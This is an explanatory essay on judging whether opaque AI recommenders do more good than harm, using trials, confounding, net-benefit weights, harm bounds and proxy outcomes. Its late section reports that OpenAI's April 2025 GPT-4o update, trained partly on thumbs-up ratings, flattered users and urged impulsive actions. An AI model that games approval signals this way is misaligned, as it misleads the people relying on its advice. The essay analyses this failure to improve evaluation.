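# How to tell whether an opaque AI recommender does more good than harm

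## What can be learned about a recommender without seeing inside it

An AI recommender is a system that proposes what a person should see, choose or do, whether the person or a machine acts on the proposal. Many recommenders are opaque, meaning that nobody outside the organisation that runs them, and sometimes nobody at all, can inspect the reasons for a particular output. People can still judge such a system by comparing what happens to those who receive its recommendations with what would have happened to them otherwise, which is roughly how medical researchers judge a drug.

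A social media feed, the most familiar case, picks a user's next few posts from thousands of candidates, usually by predicting what that user will watch, like or answer. No person checks the choice before the user sees it. AI Consult works alongside clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi and has built the tool into its patient records. GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, processes the clinician's notes in the background, and a green, yellow or red prompt appears depending on how serious a problem the model flags. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates from more than 130 survey entries how likely a person is to be arrested after release, and the judge decides how to use the estimate.

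### Secret systems and uninterpretable ones

COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the formula as a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded from the tool's documentation that people could understand the formula if the company published it. GPT-4o is harder to understand, because even engineers with full access to a large language model often cannot explain why a particular input produced a particular output.

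A defendant cannot recompute a secret score to check whether a typing error in the survey affected it. Such errors are probably common. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. Rudin points out that COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who does not know this cannot correct for it. A court or a contract can require whoever holds the missing information to hand it over.

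If a recommender is uninterpretable, nobody, including its operator, can give the true reason for an output, even under a court order. Engineers can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs, as the legal scholar Cofone notes in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*.

Neither kind of opacity stops anyone from counting what happened to people after they received a recommendation. Secrecy prevents an evaluation only when it covers the records of outcomes as well as the formula. Publishing the formula would not settle whether the recommender does more good than harm. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, observe that source code can show how an output came about without showing what it means or whether anyone should act on it.

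### One outcome seen, one missing

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to one of Penda's clinics with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. Then she saw a yellow prompt to check his heart, and when she did, she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri believes that without the prompt she would have sent the child home.

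She may well be right, but her belief is about a visit that never took place, with the same boy on the same day but no prompt. If $Y(1)$ is his outcome with the tool and $Y(0)$ is his outcome without it, the tool's effect on him is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, and we can only ever observe one of the two terms. For the same reason, we can't see which patients a prompt harmed, and nobody is likely to tell a reporter about them.

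Evaluators compare groups to estimate a recommender's average effect, which is the mean outcome with the recommender minus the mean outcome without it in the same population. But people who get a recommender are seldom similar to people who don't. In an invented example, a clinic network sees 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and clinicians open an advice tool whenever they like, mostly for the hard cases.

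| Treatment failures | Tool opened | Tool not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 64 of 800 (8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All patients | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Patients did better with the tool in both of the upper rows, but the bottom row makes it look dangerous. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the tool and how they fare. Confounding can just as easily make a recommender look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an organisation where AI use is correlated with better performance, which could happen without any help from the AI if more motivated people adopted it.

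In the invented clinics, adjusting for severity easily corrects the comparison. Half of all patients are severely ill, so the failure rate would be 4.5% if everyone had the tool and 6% if nobody did, an average effect of −1.5 percentage points. This calculation works because severity is the only confounder and was recorded. In real clinics, we can't be sure that every confounder was recorded. Assigning the tool at random balances severity and all unrecorded confounders across the groups on average.

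Chance leaves some noise behind. Say a coin toss puts 1,000 patients in each group, and 45 fail with the tool against 60 without. Another 2,000 patients would give a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: it is a range from a procedure that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Here it is

$$-0.015 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.045 \times 0.955}{1000} + \frac{0.060 \times 0.940}{1000}},$$

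or roughly −3.5 to +0.5 percentage points. A large benefit fits these data, and so does a slight harm. With ten times as many patients and the same failure rates, the interval would shrink to about −2.1 to −0.9.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who do much of Kenya's primary care) to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

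The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because clinicians were assigned at random, which left the clinics unevenly split between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that WEMU reported was in the adjusted odds, not the raw count. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial did not demonstrate a benefit, though a modest one remains possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

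### Does anyone need the mechanism?

The people who ran that trial did not need to know why GPT-4o turned a prompt yellow. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this approach by comparing opaque AI to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they had prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. London argued that trial results in medicine are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain them, and that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London held that when so little is known about causes, always preferring simple models to more accurate ones endangers patients. He would instead limit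 each system to the tasks it has been tested on, and test it against existing care before clinics adopt it.

Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and transparency. She finds that simple models tend to do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of a table of meaningful variables. Her strongest example is a rule list that a learning algorithm produced from Florida court data. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates in Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin also objects to using a second model to explain a black box, because an approximation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%. She proposes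 that regulators bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least make sellers report how well interpretable methods do.

London and Rudin disagree less than it first appears. He objects to giving up accuracy, and she says that one rarely has to, so somebody can test her claim for any given recommender by building a simple model and comparing the accuracy of the two. Her claim clearly holds for COMPAS. Free-text clinical notes are a harder case for it. Penda used a rule-based tool before AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that this tool, together with other quality work of the same period, had a large effect, but that it struggled with the variety of situations clinicians face in a day.

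People still disagree about how to handle mistakes that good accuracy figures can hide. A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia once ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. They were low-risk under existing practice, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered them. London argues that the network predicted what its data allowed, which was risk under existing care, and that the error would lie in using it to decide who needs that care. That seems right, but a readable model gives people a chance to catch the error before anyone acts on it, while an outcome study can reveal it only after patients have been exposed to it. Blackman (2025) reviewed both sides of the medical debate and found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but the case against every unexplainable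 medical tool much less so.

Much of this dispute is about predictive accuracy, which is different from benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish how well a risk score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how it affects the judge's decisions. They find at most modest effects on decisions so far. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested that effect directly in a trial that randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment's recommendation in each case. Reading the score's formula would not have revealed the results. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a language model made the decisions less accurate.

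### How far a result reaches

Mukundan and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that a randomised trial can give strong evidence of benefit without a full account of how a model works, but they think it supports a claim about only one intervention, one outcome and one setting.

The Kenyan trial's findings apply to AI Consult with GPT-4o as clinical officers used it in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and to one outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. In 1,000 encounters with red alerts that experts reviewed, the clinicians followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The trial therefore tested the model together with people who often overrode it, and does not show how the same model would perform if it answered patients directly. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public in which people who used language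 models identified medical conditions less accurately than people who used their ordinary resources, although the models did well on their own.

Evidence about one version of a recommender is also weak evidence about the next, unless someone argues that it carries over. Penda, for example, introduced one version of AI Consult in February 2024 and another in January 2025. A trial showing that AI summaries save doctors time does not show that the summaries are safe, since time saved is at best a proxy for good care. And an average over a few thousand patients cannot rule out behaviour that is very rare, or that appears only when nobody is testing.

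### Who can see what

The organisation that runs a recommender is by far the best placed to evaluate it. It knows what the system recommended, to whom and in which version, it often has the outcome data, and it can randomise. Sometimes two organisations split this role. For example, OpenAI has the model behind AI Consult, and Penda has the patients' records. Because of such splits, Mukundan and colleagues propose that the provider document the system's capabilities and limits and that the organisation deploying it justify its local use. An independent assessor would then examine whether the evidence supports that use.

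Regulators, legislators and courts can obtain the information they have the power to demand, but they often demand it late. Cofone recounts the case of nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A Senate investigation later found that the insurer's denial rate for such care had more than doubled after the tool was introduced. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the company to produce policies, training materials and records of its internal AI review board.

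According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. These figures are alarming, but they don't give an error rate, though Cofone treats them as proof of errors at scale. Out of 100,000 denials, fewer than 200 patients would have appealed, presumably many of them with strong cases, and the other denials remain unexamined. Only the operator's records, opened voluntarily or by order, could supply the error rate. Cofone proposes giving auditors the code under confidentiality agreements, regulators the validation studies, and the public aggregate results.

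Outsiders have to work with the data they can get, such as their own feeds, volunteers' data and public records. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores with its own statistical model and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that a score based on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, could produce the same pattern without using race. Such an analysis can show how scores differ between groups, which may be reason enough for concern, but not how the system computes them. Outsiders also cannot randomise the use of a recommender that somebody else controls unless they find a willing partner, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with a court.

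The order of work is much the same for any evaluator. They first choose what to compare the recommender with, because "better" has no meaning without a comparison, and then decide which outcomes count as good or harm. Next, they grade a sample of actual recommendations, which is inexpensive and can expose gross errors before they reach more people. They then run a randomised comparison to estimate the average effect or, where nobody can run one, use existing records despite the confounding in them. After deployment, they monitor the recommender, since the model, its users and the setting will keep changing.

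## Choosing the comparison and adding up good and harm

Whether a recommender does more good than harm depends on the comparator, which is whatever people would use in its place. In an invented example, a network of clinics tries three arrangements, each over 10,000 similar visits. Treatment fails in 600 visits when clinicians get no advice, in 450 when they use the network's old rule-based tool, and in 500 when they use a new language model. The language model prevents 100 failures compared with no advice but adds 50 compared with the old tool. The verdict also depends on whose outcomes count, over what period, and how much a harm weighs against a benefit.

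### Comparator, people and period

A simple way to find the comparator is to ask what would happen if the operator switched the recommender off tomorrow. If clinicians would go back to the old tool, that tool is the comparator, and the network should go back to it. If the old tool's supplier has closed, the comparator is no advice at all, and the language model is worth keeping. Operators and sellers have a motive to pick the weaker comparator, so an evaluator should name the comparator used beside every result, and report results against both when both are realistic alternatives.

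Defining harm also requires choosing a comparison. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure an action's harm relative to a default action. They suggest a placebo as the default for a medicine, and standard clinical policy as the default for a possibly negligent medical decision.

Comparing outcomes before and after a system's launch is convenient because the operator already has the records, but it can mislead if outcomes were already changing. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, give a hypothetical case in which average outcomes are better after launch than before it. But outcomes had already been improving, and the results after launch fall below the earlier trend extended past that date. If that trend would have continued without the system, the system made things worse.

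The answer also depends on who is counted and for how long. An operator who surveys a feed's current users leaves out everyone the feed has driven away, and those who remain may well be happier than the full group. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the list of people before the recommender can change who is on it. The Kenyan trial's 14 days were long enough for many badly treated infections to show up, but probably too short for most of the damage from a missed heart defect to appear.

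### Net benefit and the break-even weight

With those choices made, the simplest way to add up good and harm is

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{people helped} - w \times \text{people harmed},$$

where $w$ is how bad one harm is relative to how good one benefit is. The sum is zero when $w$ equals the number helped divided by the number harmed. This is the break-even weight, and the recommender does net good for anyone whose own $w$ is lower.

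Say a recommender advises doctors which patients to send for an invasive heart test. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease the test looks for. The recommender picks out 80 of them, along with 200 healthy patients. Assume for now that doctors would otherwise refer nobody, that they follow every recommendation, and that every sick patient gains from referral. The recommender then helps 80 people and harms 200, so the break-even weight for each harm is 80/200, or 0.4. It does more good than harm if a needless test is less than 40% as bad as finding a case is good.

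Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 as a way to evaluate prediction models. It derives the weight from the point at which someone would act. The threshold probability, $p_t$, is the chance of disease at which a person would be equally content to have the test or skip it. At that point the expected gain, $p_t$ times the benefit, equals the expected loss, $(1 - p_t)$ times the harm, so $w = p_t/(1 - p_t)$. With $n$ patients,

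$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

This is the earlier sum divided by the number of patients. A doctor who would refer at a 20% chance of disease, but no lower, accepts up to four needless tests to find one case, so $w = 0.25$. At that threshold the recommender's net benefit is $0.08 - 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.03$, equivalent to finding 30 cases per 1,000 patients with no needless tests.

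A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the model with treating everybody and treating nobody. For a risk score, the numbers of true and false positives change along the curve, because doctors refer everyone who scores above the threshold. The recommender here only gives a yes or no, so its counts stay fixed. The table adds an older tool that flagged 70 of the sick patients and 100 of the healthy ones.

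| Weight (threshold) | Refer nobody | Refer everybody | Old tool | New recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (2%) | 0 | 82 | 68 | 76 |
| 0.05 (5%) | 0 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| 0.25 (20%) | 0 | −125 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.50 (33%) | 0 | −350 | 20 | −20 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 patients, in cases found.*

The new recommender beats referring nobody at any weight below 0.4, but it beats all three alternatives only at weights between about 0.03 and 0.1, which correspond to thresholds of roughly 3% to 9%. At the 20% threshold, a clinic would do better to keep its old tool, yet a seller could truthfully advertise that the new one has a positive net benefit.

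This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each true positive benefits the patient. Even when the label is correct, the patient gains nothing if the doctor ignores the advice or would have ordered the test anyway. Decision curves are therefore a good way to screen out models that could not help even if everyone followed them.

### Who sets the weight

No one can work out from statistics alone how many needless heart tests are worth one case found. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe the choice of such values as highly subjective and add that statisticians and epidemiologists often avoid it. For a decision about one patient, the patient is the natural person to choose. For a policy that covers thousands of people, the choice should probably belong to a body that answers to them, such as a health authority that has consulted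 patients, or a legislature in the case of bail. The operator can offer a view but shouldn't have the last word, because it profits from the recommender's use. Whoever chooses should also record the weight before seeing results, because afterwards it is easy to find one that gives the answer they wanted.

Evaluators can do most of their work without choosing a weight. They can publish how many people are helped and harmed, and the break-even weight against each realistic comparator, and let readers apply their own values. In the heart-test example, suppose doctors and patients disagree about the weight but all put it between 0.15 and 0.30. The old tool is better throughout that range, so they can choose it without resolving the disagreement. If their weights ran from 0.05 to 0.30, the answer would depend on how much people mind a needless test.

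The counts are also uncertain. If 200 people were harmed and plausibly between 60 and 100 were helped, the break-even weight is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the report should give that range. The calculation is less reliable for very rare disasters, because their expected harm depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.

### A better average, or more people helped

"More good than harm" can mean that the average outcome is better, or that the recommender helps more people than it harms. A large, perfectly run randomised comparison shows whether the average is better, but it may not show whether more people are helped than harmed.

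Suppose that scores of 10, 20 and 30 on a wellbeing scale are equally common under the comparator, and scores of 11, 21 and 31 are equally common with the recommender. The average is one point higher with the recommender. Everybody may have gained a point. Or the people who would have scored 10 may now score 31, those who would have scored 20 may score 11, and those who would have scored 30 may score 21, in which case the recommender has helped a third of people and harmed two thirds. The trial results would be the same either way, because the trial records each person's score under only one of the two conditions.

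When the outcome is a plain success or failure, a trial does settle whether the recommender helps more people than it harms, but not how many it harms. Say a recommender advises people applying for housing benefit, and 50% of applications succeed under the comparator and 60% with the recommender. The share helped must exceed the share harmed by 10 percentage points. Anyone the recommender harmed would have succeeded without it, which is true of 50% of applicants, and failed with it, which is true of 40%. So it can have harmed at most 40%. In general, if the success rates are $p_0$ under the comparator and $p_1$ with the recommender,

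$$\max(0,\ p_0 - p_1) \ \le\ \text{share harmed}\ \le\ \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1),$$

which here gives anything from 0 to 40%. Both extremes fit the data:

| | Succeed either way | Helped | Harmed | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Most harm | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

If harms and benefits count equally, the net benefit is 10 per 100 applicants in both rows. If a harm counts double, the net benefit is +10 in the upper row and −30 in the lower one. The break-even weight in the lower row is 50/40, or 1.25, so anyone who counts a harm as less than 1.25 benefits can approve the recommender without knowing how many people it harmed. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) uses an equivalent rule in a case study of treatment decisions. It divides the average effect by the upper bound on harm to find the most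 extra weight on harm that still justifies going ahead, which here is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the tightest possible bounds on the share harmed when evaluators also know something about each person. The method computes bounds for each kind of person and then averages them. Suppose half the housing applicants are first-timers, whose success rate rises from 10% to 50% with the recommender, and half are experienced, whose rate falls from 90% to 70%. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%. The recommender harmed between 0 and 10% of first-timers, since only 10% would have succeeded without it, and between 20% and 30% of experienced applicants. Averaging the two groups narrows the overall range from between 0 and 40% to between 10% and 20%.

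More detail about people usually narrows the range further, but almost never to a single number. Kallus proved that the range narrows to a single number only if, for practically every kind of person whose treatment changes, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options.

Kallus also applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received either standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the share with a job within six months, and a government might have done so to save money. The data were compatible with the move harming nobody until the analysis included background information on the participants, which raised the lower bound on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who found work under private counselling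 would therefore not have found it under public counselling, though the method could not identify them.

This all assumes there is a fact about what would have happened to each applicant otherwise. Watson and Beckers consider outcomes that remain partly random even when one knows every cause. If only the recommender and pure chance affected the housing decisions, the probability of succeeding without the recommender and failing with it would be $0.5 \times 0.4$, or 20%. In reality, other hidden causes matter too, and Watson and Beckers show that without further assumptions the bounds are the same as before.

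### Should the number harmed count at all?

Richens and colleagues think it should. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four in five patients recover with either treatment, but the second kills some who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first treatment, and they propose to capture this preference by subtracting an extra penalty for harm, which they call harm aversion and write as $\lambda$. In the notation used above, $w = 1 + \lambda$. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar penalty for systems that learn to make a series of decisions, and it also measures harm against a chosen reference action.

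The penalty can change practical advice. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the benefit. However, the harm figure depends on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at no dose, and no ordinary trial observes both.

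Mueller and Pearl argue in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that evaluators can sometimes learn how many people a treatment harms by combining a trial with records of what people chose for themselves. In their invented example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, where men choose whether to take the drug, 70% survive. Giving it to all of them would reduce survival from 70% to 49%, so at least 21% of men must be people who would survive without the drug but die if they took it. The share can't be higher, because only 21% survive without the drug. Women have nearly the same trial results, but their choices and outcomes outside the trial imply that the drug harms none of them.

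Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object to basing decisions mainly on such quantities, because nobody can observe an individual effect even after the outcome is known. Sarvet and Stensrud add that a policy which penalises harm will, in general, let more people die. For example, the treatment that cures 80% and kills 20% saves 40% of patients and kills 10% who would have lived, so its break-even weight is 4. If it were the only treatment available, a health authority that gave harm a weight of 5 would withhold it. Of every 1,000 patients, 500 would then die instead of 200, and the authority could never check which patients it had protected.

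*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) replies to Mueller and Pearl by reanalysing the drug example with the men grouped by what they would have chosen. Among those who would have avoided the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. Among those who would have taken it, these figures are reversed. Ordinary average effects within the two groups therefore reveal the danger and show which men should avoid the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud proved that whenever trial data and records of people's choices together show that a treatment must have harmed somebody, the average effect is harmful in at least one of the two groups. They also point out that the example is strange, because the men were remarkably good at avoiding whichever option was certain to kill them.

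*Quantifying Harm* (2022) shows that the two sides' decision rules differ only in $\lambda$, which Dawid and Senn in effect set to zero. Almost everyone accepts giving different weights to different outcomes, such as a needless test and a missed disease. The two sides disagree about whether a death should count for more if the person would otherwise have lived.

Sarvet and Stensrud seem to have the stronger case when the decision is whether to deploy a recommender. A patient who can't tell which group she is in faces the same overall risk whether the deaths come from the disease or the treatment. But an evaluator can still use the possible number harmed to judge how much there is to gain from finding out who is at risk. If doctors could identify the men whom Mueller and Pearl's drug would kill, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud's analysis suggests looking at what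 people would have done without the recommendation. A clinic could ask clinicians to record a provisional plan before they see the advice, and then compare outcomes separately for each kind of plan.

### Groups that end up worse off

The housing recommender raised the overall success rate by 10 percentage points but lowered it by 20 points for experienced applicants. Offering it only to first-timers would raise the overall rate from 60% to 70%. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the opposite pattern, in which a new feature makes experienced users more productive but drives newcomers away. In both cases, an operator who looked only at the average would keep harming people it could easily have spared.

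Checking every possible group for harm makes false alarms likely. Suppose a recommender has no effect on anyone, and an evaluator tests 20 separate groups, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly appearing worse off. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. With 100 groups, it is about 92%. Estimates for small groups also have wide confidence intervals, so the evaluator can miss real harm in one group while investigating a false alarm in another.

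Wilder and Zhou recommend that researchers register their plan for finding such differences before they collect data, whether they name the groups in advance or specify an algorithm to search for them. An evaluator who names 20 groups can allow each test a 0.125% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the overall chance to 2.5% at most but makes real harm harder to detect. Alternatively, the evaluator can search freely in one half of the data, then measure the groups that appear to be harmed in the other half. An apparent harm that was only noise will usually shrink or disappear in the second half, while a real one should show up again if the group is large enough.

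## Choosing outcomes that stand for what matters

The outcomes people care about most, such as good health or a decent job, are often slow or expensive to measure, so evaluators measure other quantities, called proxies, in their place. A bad proxy can make a harmful recommender look good even in a perfectly run experiment, and a bigger experiment will only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

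### From the final outcome to a proxy

Suppose a national employment office runs a recommender that suggests vacancies to unemployed people. Its staff could choose a proxy in four steps:

1. Write down the final outcome, without worrying yet about whether anyone can measure it. Here it is whether people are in work that suits them two years later.
2. List what the office can measure, such as clicks on vacancies, ratings, applications, interviews and tax records.
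3. State how each measure should lead to the final outcome, and how it could rise without the outcome improving. Clicks should lead to applications and then to jobs, but a misleading job title also gets clicks.
4. Test the link on existing data before relying on it.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. The office may find that people who click on more vacancies find work sooner. But keenness is a likely confounder here, so the office needs to know whether changes to the recommender that raise clicks also raise employment. Past experiments can show this, as in these invented results:

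| Change to the recommender | Effect on clicks | Effect on share in work after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Catchier job titles | +15% | −0.9 points |
| Pay shown first | +8% | +0.6 points |
| Nearby jobs shown first | −5% | +1.2 points |
| Duplicate vacancies removed | −10% | +0.8 points |

If each experiment had 100,000 people per group and about 30% of them found work, the employment figures are accurate to within roughly 0.4 percentage points. Clicks moved in the opposite direction from employment in three of the four experiments, so the office shouldn't judge the recommender by them. Even a proxy that passes this test can fail later if the next change works differently from the earlier ones.

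### Which measures come closest

The usual measures run roughly from furthest to nearest:

| Measure | For the job recommender | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Offline accuracy | How well it predicts past users' clicks | Those clicks may not have helped anyone |
| Clicks and time spent | Vacancies opened, minutes on the site | People also click out of curiosity, habit or confusion |
| Approval ratings | Thumbs-up for a suggested vacancy | People rate the suggestion before they know how it turned out |
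| Later surveys | Satisfaction after three months | Some people don't answer, and nobody knows what they missed |
| Expert judgement | Careers advisers grade the suggestions | Advisers see the suggestion and not its result |
| Events | Employment and pay in tax records | They take time, and records can be incomplete |

Engineers measure offline accuracy first because they can calculate it from old data without showing anyone a recommendation. According to Wilder and Zhou, one question machine learning researchers have explored too little is whether better prediction led to better outcomes. Expert judgement is much closer to what matters, but experts can rate care as better even when patients do no better.

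Which measures track the goal most closely depends on what the goal is. If a chatbot is supposed to make people less lonely, a good survey is about as close as anyone can get to measuring whether it does. Events can be further from the goal than they look. Rearrest, for example, depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

### Time spent and what users want

Engagement usually means the clicks, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour that feeds predict. Social media companies have these data for every user every day. People tend to spend time on things they like, but they also spend time on things they would rather not see.

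*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

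Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Users in the study, however, rated the algorithm's tweets barely higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed much more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

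Ranking by what users say they want also relies on a proxy if the goal includes how people treat their political opponents. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new feeds were less angry and contained less political hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.

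A survey can't show what happens when a feed changes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, changed feeds without help from the platforms. They recruited 742 people who installed a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random subset of them for six weeks. The extension hid any text that a model predicted at least three in ten readers would find toxic, which came to 7% of posts, comments and replies.

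People in the group with hidden posts spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer adverts there. A platform that judged the change by engagement would reject it. But their own posts and comments were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. They spent 22% more time on a set of other websites, mostly other social media, so not all of the lost minutes became time offline.

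The lost minutes don't necessarily mean that hiding toxic posts made people worse off, because people's behaviour doesn't always show what is good for them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of someone who hates toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath. More toxicity would increase this person's engagement and make them worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments.

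The evidence on welfare is weaker. Participants in the survey experiment seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but swearing made no clear difference to the amount they wanted. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues left the claim about welfare out of the abstract when they revised the paper in 2026. The experiments do establish that toxic content increases engagement, so an evaluator who sees engagement fall can't tell whether users have lost something they valued or have stopped getting drawn into arguments.

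### When people approve of bad advice

Ratings can also be a poor measure of whether a system helps people, although they should be better than clicks because people have to decide whether they liked an answer. OpenAI relied on ratings when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

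OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model flatter users more. Engineers train such a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, they added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. That is an early assessment, and it isn't enough to blame the ratings alone for the failure.

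OpenAI did test the new version, and its offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions among real users, and the users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and released the update anyway. It has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

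The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that learns to win approval by agreeing with people will do well on any test that measures approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy being told it's a brave idea, and can click thumbs-up long before finding out how quitting works out.

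### How optimisation breaks a proxy

Thumbs-up ratings may have been a fairly good guide to quality before OpenAI trained a model on them. Clicks can also be a good guide until a recommender starts to maximise them.

Suppose a feed has 100 candidate posts. Fifty are useful and have a click rate of 20%. Forty-five are dull and have a click rate of 5%. Five are bait and have a click rate of 30%, but people regret clicking on them. A useful post has a value of +1, a dull one 0 and bait −1. Across all 100 posts, the correlation between click rate and value is about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, so clicks look like a reasonable proxy.

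| Posts shown | Average click rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 14% | 0.45 |
| The 55 with the most clicks | 21% | 0.82 |
| The 5 with the most clicks | 30% | −1 |

A feed that used clicks only to drop dull posts would serve its users well. But if it picked the five posts with the highest click rates, it would show them only clickbait. Posts can get clicks for good or bad reasons, and the harder a system searches for clicks, the more likely it is to find the posts that attract them most strongly for bad reasons. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

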